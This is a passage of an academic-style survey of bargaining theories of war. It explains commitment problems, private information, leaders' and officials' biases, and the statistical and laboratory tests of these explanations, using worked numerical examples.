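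An example with made-up figures shows how fighting can make peace possible in this model. Two equally matched states have $50 between them, and each battle costs them $10 in total. A battle has a 50% chance of destroying one side, and the survivor takes whatever is left. In an ordinary battle either side is equally likely to be destroyed, but in a surprise attack only the victim is at risk. If the states divide the $50 evenly and stop fighting, each has $25. A surprise attack is worth about $25.31 on average to the attacker, even if a victim that survives fights to the finish. Neither state can trust the other to keep the peace, so they fight. If both survive the first battle, $40 remains. An even share is now $20 and a surprise attack is worth only about $18.13, so peace becomes possible.

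The battle has solved the commitment problem by destroying part of what a treacherous attack could win. The two states could not have agreed on peace at the beginning, as Gartzke thought they should, because each would have had a reason to break the agreement while there was still $50 to be won.

The outcome depends on whether the threat to fight to the finish is believable. Suppose both states expect that, if both survived a surprise attack, they would make peace and share the remaining $30. Attacking when they have $40 is then worth $22.50, more than the $20 each would get from peace, so they have to go on fighting. Expecting an early peace makes the threat less believable, and so less able to deter an attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that such wars can end only at particular moments, and that by then both sides may be worse off than if they had conceded the whole prize at the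 start. When the stakes are high enough, the states may still fight until one collapses.

They also disagree with Powell about whether a large, rapid shift in power is sufficient for war. In their model, the size of the shift depends partly on the states' choices. Anyone who attributes a war to a commitment problem must therefore explain why the states did not choose a course with a smaller shift.

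### Secrets that last through a long war

Fearon had helped raise doubts about informational explanations of long wars, but he did not think commitment problems could replace them. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007), he wrote that most interstate wars and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, and that the combatants often seem to settle because fighting has taught them something. He argued that if a commitment problem alone kept them fighting, the war would end only when one side won or when something from outside, such as a third-party guarantee, made an agreement enforceable. He acknowledged that Leventoğlu and Slantchev had found another way for such a war to end, but objected that their model makes strong assumptions about how wars work and leaves no room for learning.

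His own model relies on both private information and an inability to commit. A government faces rebels who may be strong, in which case it can never destroy them, or weak, in which case each round of fighting may destroy them. Only the rebels know which they are. The government would like to make a modest offer that weak rebels accept and strong ones refuse. But accepting the offer reveals that the rebels are weak, and the government will then offer them less in every later round, which economists call a ratchet effect.

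Suppose that fighting is worth $10 a round to the rebels, that weak rebels survive each round with probability 0.9, and that a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Weak rebels would have to receive about $43.60 immediately to make up for the worse terms they would face later. But strong rebels would take any offer above $10 and go back to war in the next round. No offer can separate the two types, so the government can learn which type it faces only by fighting. If it starts out thinking there is a 75% chance that the rebels are weak, it will put that chance at about 27% after they have survived twenty rounds. Once the government thinks the rebels are likely enough to be strong, it makes an offer that either type would accept.

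This explains how a war can last for years without a serious peace offer and still end in a deal. It also makes private information part of the cause of a long war. But Fearon thought the inability to commit was essential. He expected an almost immediate settlement if the government could make binding offers and repeat them quickly.

*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström 2023) showed that this need not be true. In its model, a war can last even though settlements are binding and offers can follow one another without delay. Suppose that while two sides fight, each gets 40% of the prize and the remaining 20% is wasted. A strong rebel group can hold out indefinitely, so it will not accept less than 40%. A weak one has about a 40% chance of collapsing in each year of fighting. The government is in almost no danger of collapse, thinks there is a 75% chance that the rebels are weak, and discounts the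 future at 5% a year. By fighting on, it can expect the equivalent of about 81% of the prize. Giving up 40% would leave it with only 60%, so it will not do so until it has fought long enough to become less confident that the rebels are weak. For these values, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies at least a 60% chance that strong rebels will have to fight for a year or more.

The formula shows that, under the informational account, a war can continue even when both sides have every opportunity to make a binding peace. It does not show that one secret can sustain a war for decades, because it gives only a minimum, which for these values falls to zero before the end of the third year. Neither model of long wars addresses Powell's other complaint, since in both a government that knew from the start that its opponent was strong would have no reason to hold out for better terms.

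Powell wrote that his approach should not be seen as discounting informational explanations, which he said had made fundamental contributions to the study of war. He studied states with no secrets because this made commitment problems easier to isolate, and he expected many actual wars to involve both mechanisms. He also thought theory alone could rarely rule out an informational explanation. When states have private information, a modeller can make almost any behaviour consistent with some equilibrium, so scholars may have to judge which mechanism more convincingly explains a group of cases.

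### Hidden arming

In Powell's main example, the declining state knows that its rival will grow stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, which a state may be able to hide. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength when it is too late to prevent. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, wrote that the model's main innovation is the delay between arming and becoming stronger, which gives the threatened state time to attack.

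A variation on Powell's example shows how strong a suspicion must be to cause an attack. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 only if it has a secret weapons programme. If the threatened state waits, it can expect to keep $68 a year if there is no programme and $44 if there is one. Fighting now is worth $48. It therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is greater than five in six. If the programme would raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.9, the threatened state attacks if it thinks that chance is greater than one in two. In general, if *q* is the probability of a programme, patient states fight when *q*Δ(1 − *L*) > *L*, which is Powell's condition applied to the expected shift in power.

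The calculation takes the suspicion as given, whereas Debs and Monteiro also model the decision to arm. In their model, full information would prevent the war, but only because a state that could not hide its arming would be deterred from it. Secrecy matters only because the arming state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength.

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the Iraq War of 2003, which they attributed to American uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programmes. In another post on the blog, Spaniel objected that imperfect information could not explain the war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. Fearon suggested why Iraq had not settled the matter earlier by opening itself to inspection. He believed Saddam feared that inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also allow the United States to undermine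 his regime, for example by revealing to his domestic enemies that he did not have the weapons. The United States could not credibly promise not to do this, so on that reading a commitment problem kept Iraq from revealing its private information.

Uncertainty about a rising state's aims can have a different effect from uncertainty about its arms. *Hedging for Better Bets*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The declining state adopts limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to feign friendship and so makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the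 rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

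## Domestic politics: leaders and officials whose interests differ from the state's

The models described so far treat each state as a unitary actor. In real governments, leaders have their own interests, and so do the officials who inform their decisions. A model that allows for this can produce war between two states that know everything about each other and can keep their promises.

In Fearon's $100 dispute, war is worth $30 to each state, which leaves a bargaining range of $40. Suppose we add a political benefit that A's leader gets from fighting. If the benefit is worth $25, the leader will settle for $55, and B can still agree because it needs only $30. If the benefit is worth $50, the leader needs $80, and adding B's $30 makes $110, which is more than there is to divide. Any benefit above $40 leaves no settlement that both sides prefer to war, because avoiding war saves the two states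 only $40 in total.

The benefit has to come from fighting itself. A leader who would be just as popular after winning a concession through negotiation has no extra reason to fight. Escaping the costs of war isn't enough either. If neither leader bore any of those costs, war would be worth $50 to each, and an even split would still satisfy both.

### When a payment cannot prevent war

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) built a model around the person whose consent a country needs to go to war, who might be a monarch, a general or the median voter. They defined political bias as that person's share of the gains from war divided by the person's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. A leader who would keep much of the plunder, or whose friends would get the contracts, has a bias above 1. One who would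 lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

Both countries know each other's wealth and chances of winning. War destroys a fraction *C* of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. Suppose country A has wealth *w*<sub>A</sub>, a chance *p* of winning and a leader with bias β. If no one offers a payment, that leader prefers war when

β*pGw*<sub>B</sub> > [*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*]*w*<sub>A</sub>.

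In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, countries A and B each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10 on each side, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A's leader has a bias of β, counting plunder and payments at β times their value. War is therefore worth 20β − 30 to A's leader, who wants it if β is above 1.5. B's leader is unbiased, expects to lose 10 on average from a war, and will pay up to 10 to avoid one. A payment of at least 20 − 30/β will prevent war. That minimum is 5 when β is 2 and 10 when β is 3. If β is above 3, A's leader wants more than B's leader will pay, and the countries fight. If both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both want war and neither will pay to prevent it.

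Two unbiased leaders never fight in this model if they can make payments and keep promises. Jackson and Morelli offered this as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other. The explanation requires democratic leaders to be less biased on average than other leaders, which Jackson and Morelli hypothesized but did not measure.

In their own model, voters also have a reason to prefer a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without a fight, whereas an unbiased leader would collect nothing. If both countries choose such leaders, the result is war, so in the equilibria that avoid war, one side's choice of a biased leader limits how biased a leader the other side can choose.

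Voters who choose a leader before they know what will be at stake may misjudge how much bias is safe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the winner of a future war will take 40 and a 10% chance that it will take 60. A leader with a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 if the figure is 40 and goes to war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 keeps the peace either way but collects only 5 if the figure is 40. On average, the more biased leader is worth 8 to the citizens and the less biased one 5.5, so they choose the more biased leader and accept a one in ten chance of war, even though neither side will have private information when the crisis comes.

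If countries cannot commit to peace after receiving a payment, more wars become possible, and a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. For example, a payment of 10 might raise the recipient's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, so the recipient takes the money and still attacks, while a payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace.

A war fought by a leader with a bias of 4 leaves the citizens of the aggressive country worse off, so they should be willing to pay the leader to avoid it. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, summarises two reasons they might not manage to. First, he had shown in another article that when some groups profit from war and others suffer from it, a biased leader causes war only if moving wealth between the groups is costly. Otherwise the leader could make peace and compensate the groups that would have profited.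 The second reason is a commitment problem inside the state, which arises when leaders fight to stay in power. The public could promise to keep such a leader in office in return for peace, but would have no reason to honour the promise once the danger of war had passed.

### Leaders who fear losing office

The theory of diversionary war holds that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to keep their jobs. This is rational only if conflict improves a leader's chances of staying in office. A leader's insecurity may lead to conflict, but conflict also changes how secure the leader is, so researchers who test the theory have to separate the two effects.

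Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, used a two-stage statistical model and data on all leaders between 1919 and 1992 to estimate how the risk of losing office and the likelihood of initiating an international crisis affect each other. The results went against the theory. Leaders became less likely to initiate a crisis as their risk of losing office rose, and those who were more likely to initiate one were also more likely to lose office. In later work, Chiozza and Goemans found that becoming the target of a crisis had no discernible effect on a leader's survival in office, so they saw no sign that the public rallies round a leader under threat.

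They also found that insecure leaders were targeted less often. Rivals may avoid confronting a leader who could benefit from a war, or may offer concessions early. Jackson and Morelli's example also has a moderately biased leader who receives a payment, and no war follows. The fact that insecure leaders start few crises is therefore weaker evidence against the diversionary motive than it first appears, though it still counts against the claim that the motive often leads to conflict.

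Averages may also hide differences between leaders. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ*, a later analysis of the years 1919 to 2001, found that hawks were more likely than doves to initiate a crisis, but that the gap narrowed as the risk of removal from office rose.

In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argued that a leader's incentive for conflict depends on how the leader expects to lose office. Leaders who expect a coup or a revolution have much to gain from conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true for those who expect to leave in a regular way, such as through an election.

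Some made-up figures show why this could matter. Suppose staying in office is worth $100 to a leader, retiring after a lost election is worth $60, and being overthrown is worth nothing. War gives the leader an even chance of winning and staying in office or losing and being overthrown, so it is worth $50 on average. A leader about to lose an election gives up $60 to take that gamble, so war is even less attractive to the leader than to the state. A leader about to fall in a coup gives up nothing and gains $50 on average, which is enough to eliminate the bargaining range in the $100 dispute.

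Chiozza and Goemans narrow the diversionary theory to leaders who fear removal by force, which helps explain why leaders' insecurity in general did not predict aggression in their earlier study. They tested the argument on more than 80 years of international conflict and on the history of Central American leaders from the mid-nineteenth century to 1918. But countries where leaders fear coups differ in many other ways from countries where they fear elections, and some of those differences could also make conflict more likely.

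### What officials tell their leaders

Leaders get most of their information from others. Davis asked what happens when the officials who gather it are keener on war than the leader. In his model, which he presented as a very preliminary draft, an intelligence agency knows how strong state A is, but A's leader does not. The agency puts extra weight on success in war and reports to the leader, who then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to state B.

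Suppose war costs each side $20, and A's chance of winning the $100 prize is 70% if it is strong, 50% if it is of medium strength and zero if it is weak. B knows which is true. It will settle for $10 if A is strong and $30 if A is of medium strength, so the leader should demand $90 from a strong position and $70 from a medium one. Suppose also that the agency values victory in war at twice what the leader does. If A is of medium strength, the agency values war at 2 × $50 − $20 = $80, which is more than the $70 it would get from a settlement. It therefore has a reason to report that A is strong, knowing that B will reject the $90 demand and fight. If A is weak, the agency tells the truth, because A would lose a war.

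The leader understands this and infers from a report of strength only that A is not weak. If three in four such reports come from a strong A, the leader faces the same gamble as in the earlier example of tough and soft rivals and demands $90, so war follows one such report in four. This time the leader doesn't know A's own strength. A milder bias in the agency would do no harm. If the agency valued victory at only one and a half times what the leader does, a war at medium strength would be worth $55 to it, and it would report honestly.

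The result depends on B knowing more about A's strength than A's leader does. Davis called this assumption implausible but adopted it to make the point clear. If B were equally unsure whether A was strong or medium, the two sides would share an estimate and could settle on the basis of it. An agency could more plausibly distort what it tells its leader about the rival's strength. But the rival knows its own strength, so the leader's ignorance would then be an ordinary case of private information, which the state's own spies could have reduced.

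Graham Allison's well-known theory of bureaucratic politics holds that officials recommend whatever suits their department, so diplomats favour talks and defence officials favour force. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested this against what advisers told American presidents in private. He identified 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when a president considered using force, and collected 5,404 statements by 176 speakers, mostly from published government records. He coded 475 passages by hand as being about an adversary's military or political characteristics, then used them to train a program to sort the rest. In tests, the program classified 88% of passages correctly. He also coded by hand the policies that State and Defense Department officials recommended.

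State Department officials talked more than defence officials about an adversary's politics, such as its domestic unity and its willingness to bear losses, and they expressed more uncertainty. Schub attributed the uncertainty largely to the subject, since political characteristics are harder to observe than troops and missiles. Seven years after American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was still surprised that the North Vietnamese "seem to be able to take unlimited losses". But diplomats were as likely as defence officials to recommend aggressive policies.

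That last finding is some evidence against the premise of Davis's model. Presidents can choose advisers who share their aims and dismiss those who mislead them, as Kennedy dismissed CIA officials after the Bay of Pigs. But the evidence is indirect, because Schub measured what advisers said and recommended, and an agency that wanted war could overstate its country's chances without recommending anything. His records also cover only one government.

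The kind of adviser who reaches a leader can affect the leader's judgment even if no one lies. Before the Iraq War, George W. Bush's administration limited advice from the officials best placed to judge Iraqi politics. Schub argues that this helps explain why the administration misjudged how Iraqis would receive American troops and whether Iraq would hold together, and why its worst errors concerned politics more than military strength.

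In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost (2024) finds that states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they started since the Second World War. He compared the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and spies advise leaders, using a new cross-national data set and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. In what he calls integrated institutions, officials have regular access to the leader and can check one another's claims. Siloed institutions give officials access but keep them from seeing each other's information, so errors go unchallenged. Fragmented institutions shut officials out of the leader's decisions, and those officials have little reason to gather good information or speak candidly.

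Jost found that leaders with integrated institutions were less likely to miscalculate. India had no such institutions in 1961, when Jawaharlal Nehru ordered military outposts into territory disputed with China, thinking China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that the Chinese deployments made the outposts impossible to hold, but their warning did not reach him effectively. Jost argues that leaders often knowingly accept the risk of miscalculation, because well-informed, well-connected officials can also turn the public against a leader or help to remove one.

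A leader who shuts out officials for fear of a coup also has, according to Chiozza and Goemans, a personal reason to start a conflict. If such leaders do badly in crises, it is therefore hard to tell whether they were poorly informed or knowingly took a gamble that was bad for the state.

Jost's findings also bear on Gartzke's claim that rational states cannot predictably underestimate their rivals. A rational leader who knew that officials were holding things back would become less certain of victory, but not more optimistic. That uncertainty could still make war more frequent, which fits the informational account. If leaders with poor institutions are instead consistently overoptimistic, as Jost's description of miscalculation suggests, they are not properly allowing for the quality of their advice, and the error is misperception.

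### When a leader's stake is hidden

A defender of the informational account can accept that leaders have personal stakes in war and reply that rivals usually do not know what those stakes are. Schub treats a hostile leader's preferences as part of resolve, and notes that resolve is typically impossible to observe in advance. Domestic politics would then be one source of the private information that Fearon described.

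Suppose that B's leader might gain a political benefit of $20 from fighting. B will settle for $50 if the benefit exists and for $30 if it does not. If A knew which was true, it would demand $50 or $70 accordingly and there would be no war. If A knows only that three leaders in four have no such benefit, demanding $70 earns it $60 on average, compared with a certain $50 from demanding $50. A therefore demands $70, and one time in four there is a war because A did not know that the leader stood to benefit from fighting.

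Leaders also have reason to misrepresent these stakes. A leader who faces no threat at home can claim that the generals would revolt over any concession, because a leader who seems to need a war gets better terms. Others have reason to hide how weak they are, as Saddam Hussein did on Fearon's reading of the Iraq War.

The reply works only if the leader's personal gain from war is smaller than the two states' combined costs of fighting. If B's leader gains $50 from fighting, A has no acceptable offer to make even if it learns this. How often leaders stand to gain that much is unknown, but the threshold falls as war gets cheaper. If fighting cost each state $5 instead of $20, a political benefit of just over $10 would rule out a settlement, however well A understood the leader's position.

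## Statistical tests: can the data tell the explanations apart?

Suppose two states dispute $100 a year, and a war would permanently cost each of them $20 a year. A offers B $40 a year. B refuses, fights and loses. The public record shows these events, and any of the explanations discussed so far could account for them.

A may have hidden its strength. Suppose A would win half the time if it was strong and a fifth of the time if it was weak, and B had good reason to think there was a two in three chance that A was weak. B then expected to win 70% of the time, which made war worth $50 to it. Alternatively, B may have had good evidence that the odds were even, but been overconfident and still put its chance at 70%. A third possibility is that B judged the odds correctly and feared decline. War was then worth only $30 to B, but A would soon be certain of winning and would then leave B with at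 most $20. Finally, B's leader may have expected a political benefit worth $50 from fighting, which raised the value of war from $30 to $80, more than A could afford to offer.

Each such record would fit all four explanations, a problem called observational equivalence, so collecting a thousand of them would not help. Researchers would need to compare what B believed with what was true, but private information is by definition missing from the evidence that rivals and observers had at the time. Often the only evidence of a state's resolve is the war that its resolve is meant to explain.

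The explanations remain hard to tell apart even when historians know a good deal about a war. In 1864 Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, went to war with Brazil and later attacked Argentina as well. By some estimates the war killed as many as two-thirds of all Paraguayans. In *Logics of War*, a study of why some wars are far more destructive than others, Weisiger (2013) found that López, whom traditional histories portrayed as a psychopath, had grounds for both optimism and fear. He could be optimistic because Paraguay had the largest and best-equipped army in the region, and a powerful Argentine governor had reportedly promised to fight on its side. He had reason to fear because Brazil and Argentina, whose rivalry had long protected Paraguay, were drawing closer together.

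Weisiger thinks the fear mattered more. López began to seek realistic terms only after his enemies had entered Paraguay, when he could no longer win the kind of victory that would have stopped the country's decline. A state's behavior during a war can therefore help show why it is fighting.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make different predictions about leaders' errors, how long wars last, the years before a war, and the effect of better intelligence.

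| | Private information | Misperception | Commitment problem | Leader's private stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors about rivals | Average out | Lean one way | Not needed | Not needed |
| Length of wars | Short if fighting is intense | Long if leaders explain away bad news | Often long | Limited by what the public will bear |
| Power shifts before wars | Not needed | Not needed | Common | Not needed |
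| Better observation of rivals | Fewer disputes | Little change if leaders misread what they see | Little change if the shift is already visible | Little change |

Formal theorists have found exceptions to several of these entries. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, private information can sustain a long war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, better observation averts preventive wars by deterring states from arming in secret. So a result that matches one entry is only modest evidence for the explanation heading that column.

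### How long wars last

Powell cites the lengths of past wars as part of his case that secrets cannot explain long wars. The 78 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

However, years are a crude measure of how much the combatants could have learned. A guerrilla war with few battles may reveal less in five years than a conventional war in a month. Most interstate wars are also much shorter than the average. In Weisiger's data the mean is 419 days, close to Powell's figure, but the median is 120. About a tenth of the wars were both long and intense, and these caused 86% of all battle deaths.

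Weisiger reasoned that if two states fight because they disagree about how a war would go, heavier fighting should correct their expectations faster and bring an earlier settlement. If a leader fights for private benefit, the public should also lose patience sooner when the fighting is heavy. So wars of either sort could be long or intense, but not both. A state that fights to prevent its own decline has less reason to settle, because learning how the war is going does not remove the threat of decline.

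He tested this on 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. No data set records how much governments feared decline, so he measured how far the two sides' relative power had shifted in the ten years before the war. He measured power with an index that combines population, urban population, the size of the armed forces, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. The measure of the shift is zero if the ratio of power did not change, and 0.5 if one side began the decade twice as strong as the other and ended it equal.

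Wars that followed larger shifts lasted longer, killed more soldiers and cost governments more. Weisiger's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure (0.22) lowers the chance that a war will end at any given moment by 25 to 30%. His model predicts that wars following a small shift have a median length of under two months, and that about 6% last more than a year. After a large shift, the median is about half a year, and more than a third last over a year. The share of wars that kill more than 100,000 soldiers rises from well under 1% to about 10%.

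He also separated wars that ended in a settlement from those that ended because one side could no longer fight. The model predicts that a war that follows a small shift will typically reach a settlement in about three months, while fewer than a quarter of wars that follow a large shift will settle within two years. Large shifts also bring quicker conquests. They raise the chance that a war ends in conquest from just over 5% to more than 50%, and the chance that at least one side tries a risky strategy of rapid manoeuvre from about 5% to about 35%. A state that needs a decisive victory to halt its decline has reason to take such risks. Hidden information could explain a long war, but it would not obviously explain why large shifts bring slower settlements together with quicker conquests and riskier strategies.

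The evidence is weaker for the informational account's own prediction, that heavier fighting brings faster settlement. In the full sample, heavier fighting did not significantly speed settlement. When Weisiger allowed the effect to vary with the size of the power shift, heavier fighting sped settlement after small shifts and delayed it after large ones. But both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so if there were no real effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large up to one time in ten.

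Wars were also shorter and less deadly when the losing side was more democratic, mainly because they reached a settlement sooner. That fits the idea that voters stop leaders from prolonging wars for private benefit, but it does not show that leaders start wars for that reason.

Weisiger acknowledges that his measure of decline is imperfect. Britain fought the Crimean War partly because it feared Russia would take Constantinople, which had not happened and so could not appear in the figures. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high although neither side clearly feared decline. The link between power shifts and destructive wars is also statistically significant only when the model controls for other factors, such as terrain.

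Weisiger saw no reason other than fear why a power shift before a war should make the war worse. But a rapid shift may also make relative strength harder to judge, as Gibilisco and colleagues suggested early cannons did. Measuring power shifts would then capture uncertainty as well as fear. However, if uncertainty were the main cause of these wars, heavier fighting should end them sooner, and Weisiger's estimates suggest the reverse.

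Misperception is harder to rule out. Brazil apparently had no plan to do what López feared. It saw his attack as proof that no agreement with him could last, and it refused every offer of talks. Weisiger argues that demands for unconditional surrender regularly arise this way. In the statistics, such a war looks as if a commitment problem caused it, even though each side misjudged the other's intentions.

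All of these tests compare wars with other wars. They can help explain why some wars are so destructive, but they cannot show that power shifts make war more likely, because they do not include crises that ended peacefully.

### Whether watching a rival prevents conflict

A new weapon may have little visible effect on the record of wars even if it changes the balance of power, because the weaker side can anticipate defeat and concede more. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) therefore chose to study reconnaissance satellites, because bargaining was less likely to hide their effects. Among pairs of states between 1950 and 2010, disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the target had satellites, and especially if both did.

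In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that the result holds after accounting for material power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They also explain why satellites might keep the peace when other kinds of spying do not. A state that learns of a rival's weakness from a secret agent cannot easily use the knowledge in negotiations, because the rival would then repair the weakness, so the state is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Satellites remain useful even when everyone knows about them, so both sides can take their advantage into account when bargaining.

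The finding fits the theory of commitment problems as well as the informational account. Early and Gartzke think satellites help mainly by making surprise attacks harder, and Powell counted the temptation to strike first as a commitment problem. In the earlier example of two equal states, attacking first raised a state's chance of winning to 65%. If satellites cut that figure to 60%, attacking would be worth $48 a year instead of $52, and an even split of $50 would keep the peace even though neither state had learned anything about the other's strength or resolve.

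States with satellites also tend to be rich, and several have nuclear weapons, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of satellites from the effects of wealth and nuclear weapons. Exposure is also not always enough to stop aggression, as Gartzke and Early wrote while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. Russia then invaded. They later pointed out that satellites helped Ukrainian forces see where Russia was preparing to strike. Although satellites can photograph troops, they cannot show how long a country will go on fighting.

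### Measuring uncertainty

A more direct test would compare how uncertain states were about each other with how often they fought. In *Empirically Assessing the Bargaining Theory of War*, Gartzke and Poast (2017) ask how much uncertainty makes war possible, in what circumstances, and which kinds are most dangerous. The kind matters because, as Fey and Ramsay showed, hidden costs and hidden strength affect bargaining differently. Researchers cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they use proxies, measurable quantities they expect to rise and fall with it.

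One common proxy for private information is the balance of power. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a former consensus that evenly matched states are less certain who would win and therefore more inclined to fight. But the outcome can be uncertain without private information. If two states both know that each has an even chance of winning, the proxy is at its highest even though neither is hiding anything, and they can settle because they agree on what war is worth.

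Bas and Schub (2016) rejected the balance of power and similar proxies for uncertainty as imprecise and unsuited to the theory. Using their own measure of uncertainty about a war's outcome, they found that greater uncertainty made states more cautious. Their measure does not isolate private information, so this finding neither tests nor contradicts Fearon's informational account.

The balance of power may not even track how uncertain governments are. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, derives the opposite expectation from informational theories, that unequal adversaries should generate more uncertainty than equal ones. She used software to analyse the wording of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments by American intelligence agencies. The analysts appeared at least as uncertain about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. Their wording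 may not reflect what presidents believed, but it gives little support for using inequality of power as a measure of uncertainty.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, used public estimates of countries' military capabilities to measure uncertainty and study why it is greater about some states than others. They argued that it depends on both the state being assessed and its strategic environment. Their measures are closer to the theory's idea of hidden strength than the balance of power is. But public estimates do not include secret intelligence, and they cover capabilities, not resolve. They also cannot show whether a state knows its own strength better than outsiders do.

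Political events offer another proxy. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) uses changes in the domestic coalitions of third parties, the outside states that might respond to a crisis. Covering disputes between 1920 and 2001, it argues that leaders are more likely to form inconsistent estimates of their rivals, and to fight, when these coalitions change. The changes are easy to date, but a new coalition may also have different goals, which could affect the risk of war even if everyone knew them.

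Some researchers try to estimate quantities that no one recorded, such as resolve, from the pattern of conflict. Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, begin with a model in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. They relate strength, resolve and beliefs to observable characteristics of states, and estimate these relationships on the assumption that states behave as the model predicts. The estimates can be trusted only if that assumption is right. For example, if overconfidence caused a war, the method might attribute the war to a low cost of fighting.

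Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict* treats the start of a conflict as the result of two unseen processes, one of which produces information problems, but the data show only whether a conflict began. To separate the processes, a researcher generally needs factors that affect only one of them, which are hard to find when power, resolve and secrecy influence each other.

### Whether leaders' errors lean one way

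Coletta and Gartzke's correction left no fixed rate of war to compare with the record, so researchers who want to know whether leaders err systematically have to look at what leaders believed. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub measured the certainty expressed in more than 850 texts by individual speakers, taken from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises involving the United States. Under the informational account, greater certainty about an opponent's military should make war less likely, but Schub expected this to hold only when the certainty was justified.

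He expects unjustified certainty, which he calls overprecision, to be most common when the officials who oversee diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, and when the leader has no combat experience. Under those conditions greater certainty could make war more likely, and the documents supported this prediction. It also fits his other finding that State Department officials express more uncertainty than defence officials, since excluding the State Department would remove some of the doubt from a president's advice.

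This compares hidden information with misperception more directly than the studies of war duration do. But Schub used the conditions in which officials made their estimates to infer which ones were overprecise, and his documents cover only the American side. The decision for war might also explain the confident advice, if a president who had already decided to fight then excluded the diplomats.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials, but officials can be too sure of their judgements (overprecision) without consistently underestimating their rivals (optimism).

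Even so, excessive certainty can increase the risk of war. In the earlier example of tough and soft rivals, A demands $90 instead of the safe $70 only if it thinks the chance that B is soft is above two in three. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that B is soft, but A inflates it to 90%. A then demands $90, and war follows 40% of the time. If the evidence instead supports a 60% chance that B is tough, inflating that to 90% changes nothing, because A would have demanded $70 anyway. In this example, A's errors can only add wars, even though they favour neither kind of rival.

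## Laboratory bargaining games: hidden costs against unenforceable promises

Historical records rarely show exactly what each government knew about its rival. In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides what the players know and whether they can break their promises, and so can study each separately. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used such a game to test both private information and commitment problems, and paired it with an archival study of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

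### The ten-point game

Seventy Harvard students took part in February 2011. Each played a national leader bargaining with another country over a prize worth 10 points. Player A demands a share, and player B either provisionally agrees or goes to war. The countries are equally strong at this stage, so war gives each 5 points, minus a cost of 2. If B agrees, A becomes stronger and states its final demand. B can accept it or fight, but war would now give A 7 points and B 3, again minus a cost of 2 each.

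Quek varied whether the computer enforced A's original demand and whether the players knew each other's costs. Without enforcement, A could ask for more in the second stage. Some students knew that both sides' costs were 2. The others knew only their own cost and that the computer would give each player a cost between 0 and 4.

Each student played five games with enforcement and five without, changing opponents but always staying in the same information condition. Quek paid 50 cents a point for nine randomly chosen rounds, and the students earned about $20 on average.

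Without enforcement, B has good reason to fight immediately. A war in the first stage is worth 3 points to B, but a later war would be worth only 1, so if B waits, A can demand 9 of the 10 points. With enforcement, A can demand 7 points and B can accept the other 3 without worrying that A will demand more later.

War broke out in 59% of games without enforcement and 20% of games with it. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives the rates for all four conditions. The last column shows what the model implies when both players' costs are 2.

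| | Costs known | Costs hidden | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises enforced | 17% | 23% | No war |
| Promises not enforced | 63% | 55% | War |

The effect of enforcement held up when Quek switched the rules after the fifth game. In the next game, the war rate rose from 22% to 67% among students who lost enforcement and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it.

The students also seem to have fought for the reason the theory gives. Without enforcement, 89% of wars began in the first stage, before power shifted. When B agreed to the first demand, A offered B less in the second stage 93% of the time. In five more rounds with known costs, B could also attack before hearing A's demand. War occurred in 73% of these games without enforcement and 8% with it.

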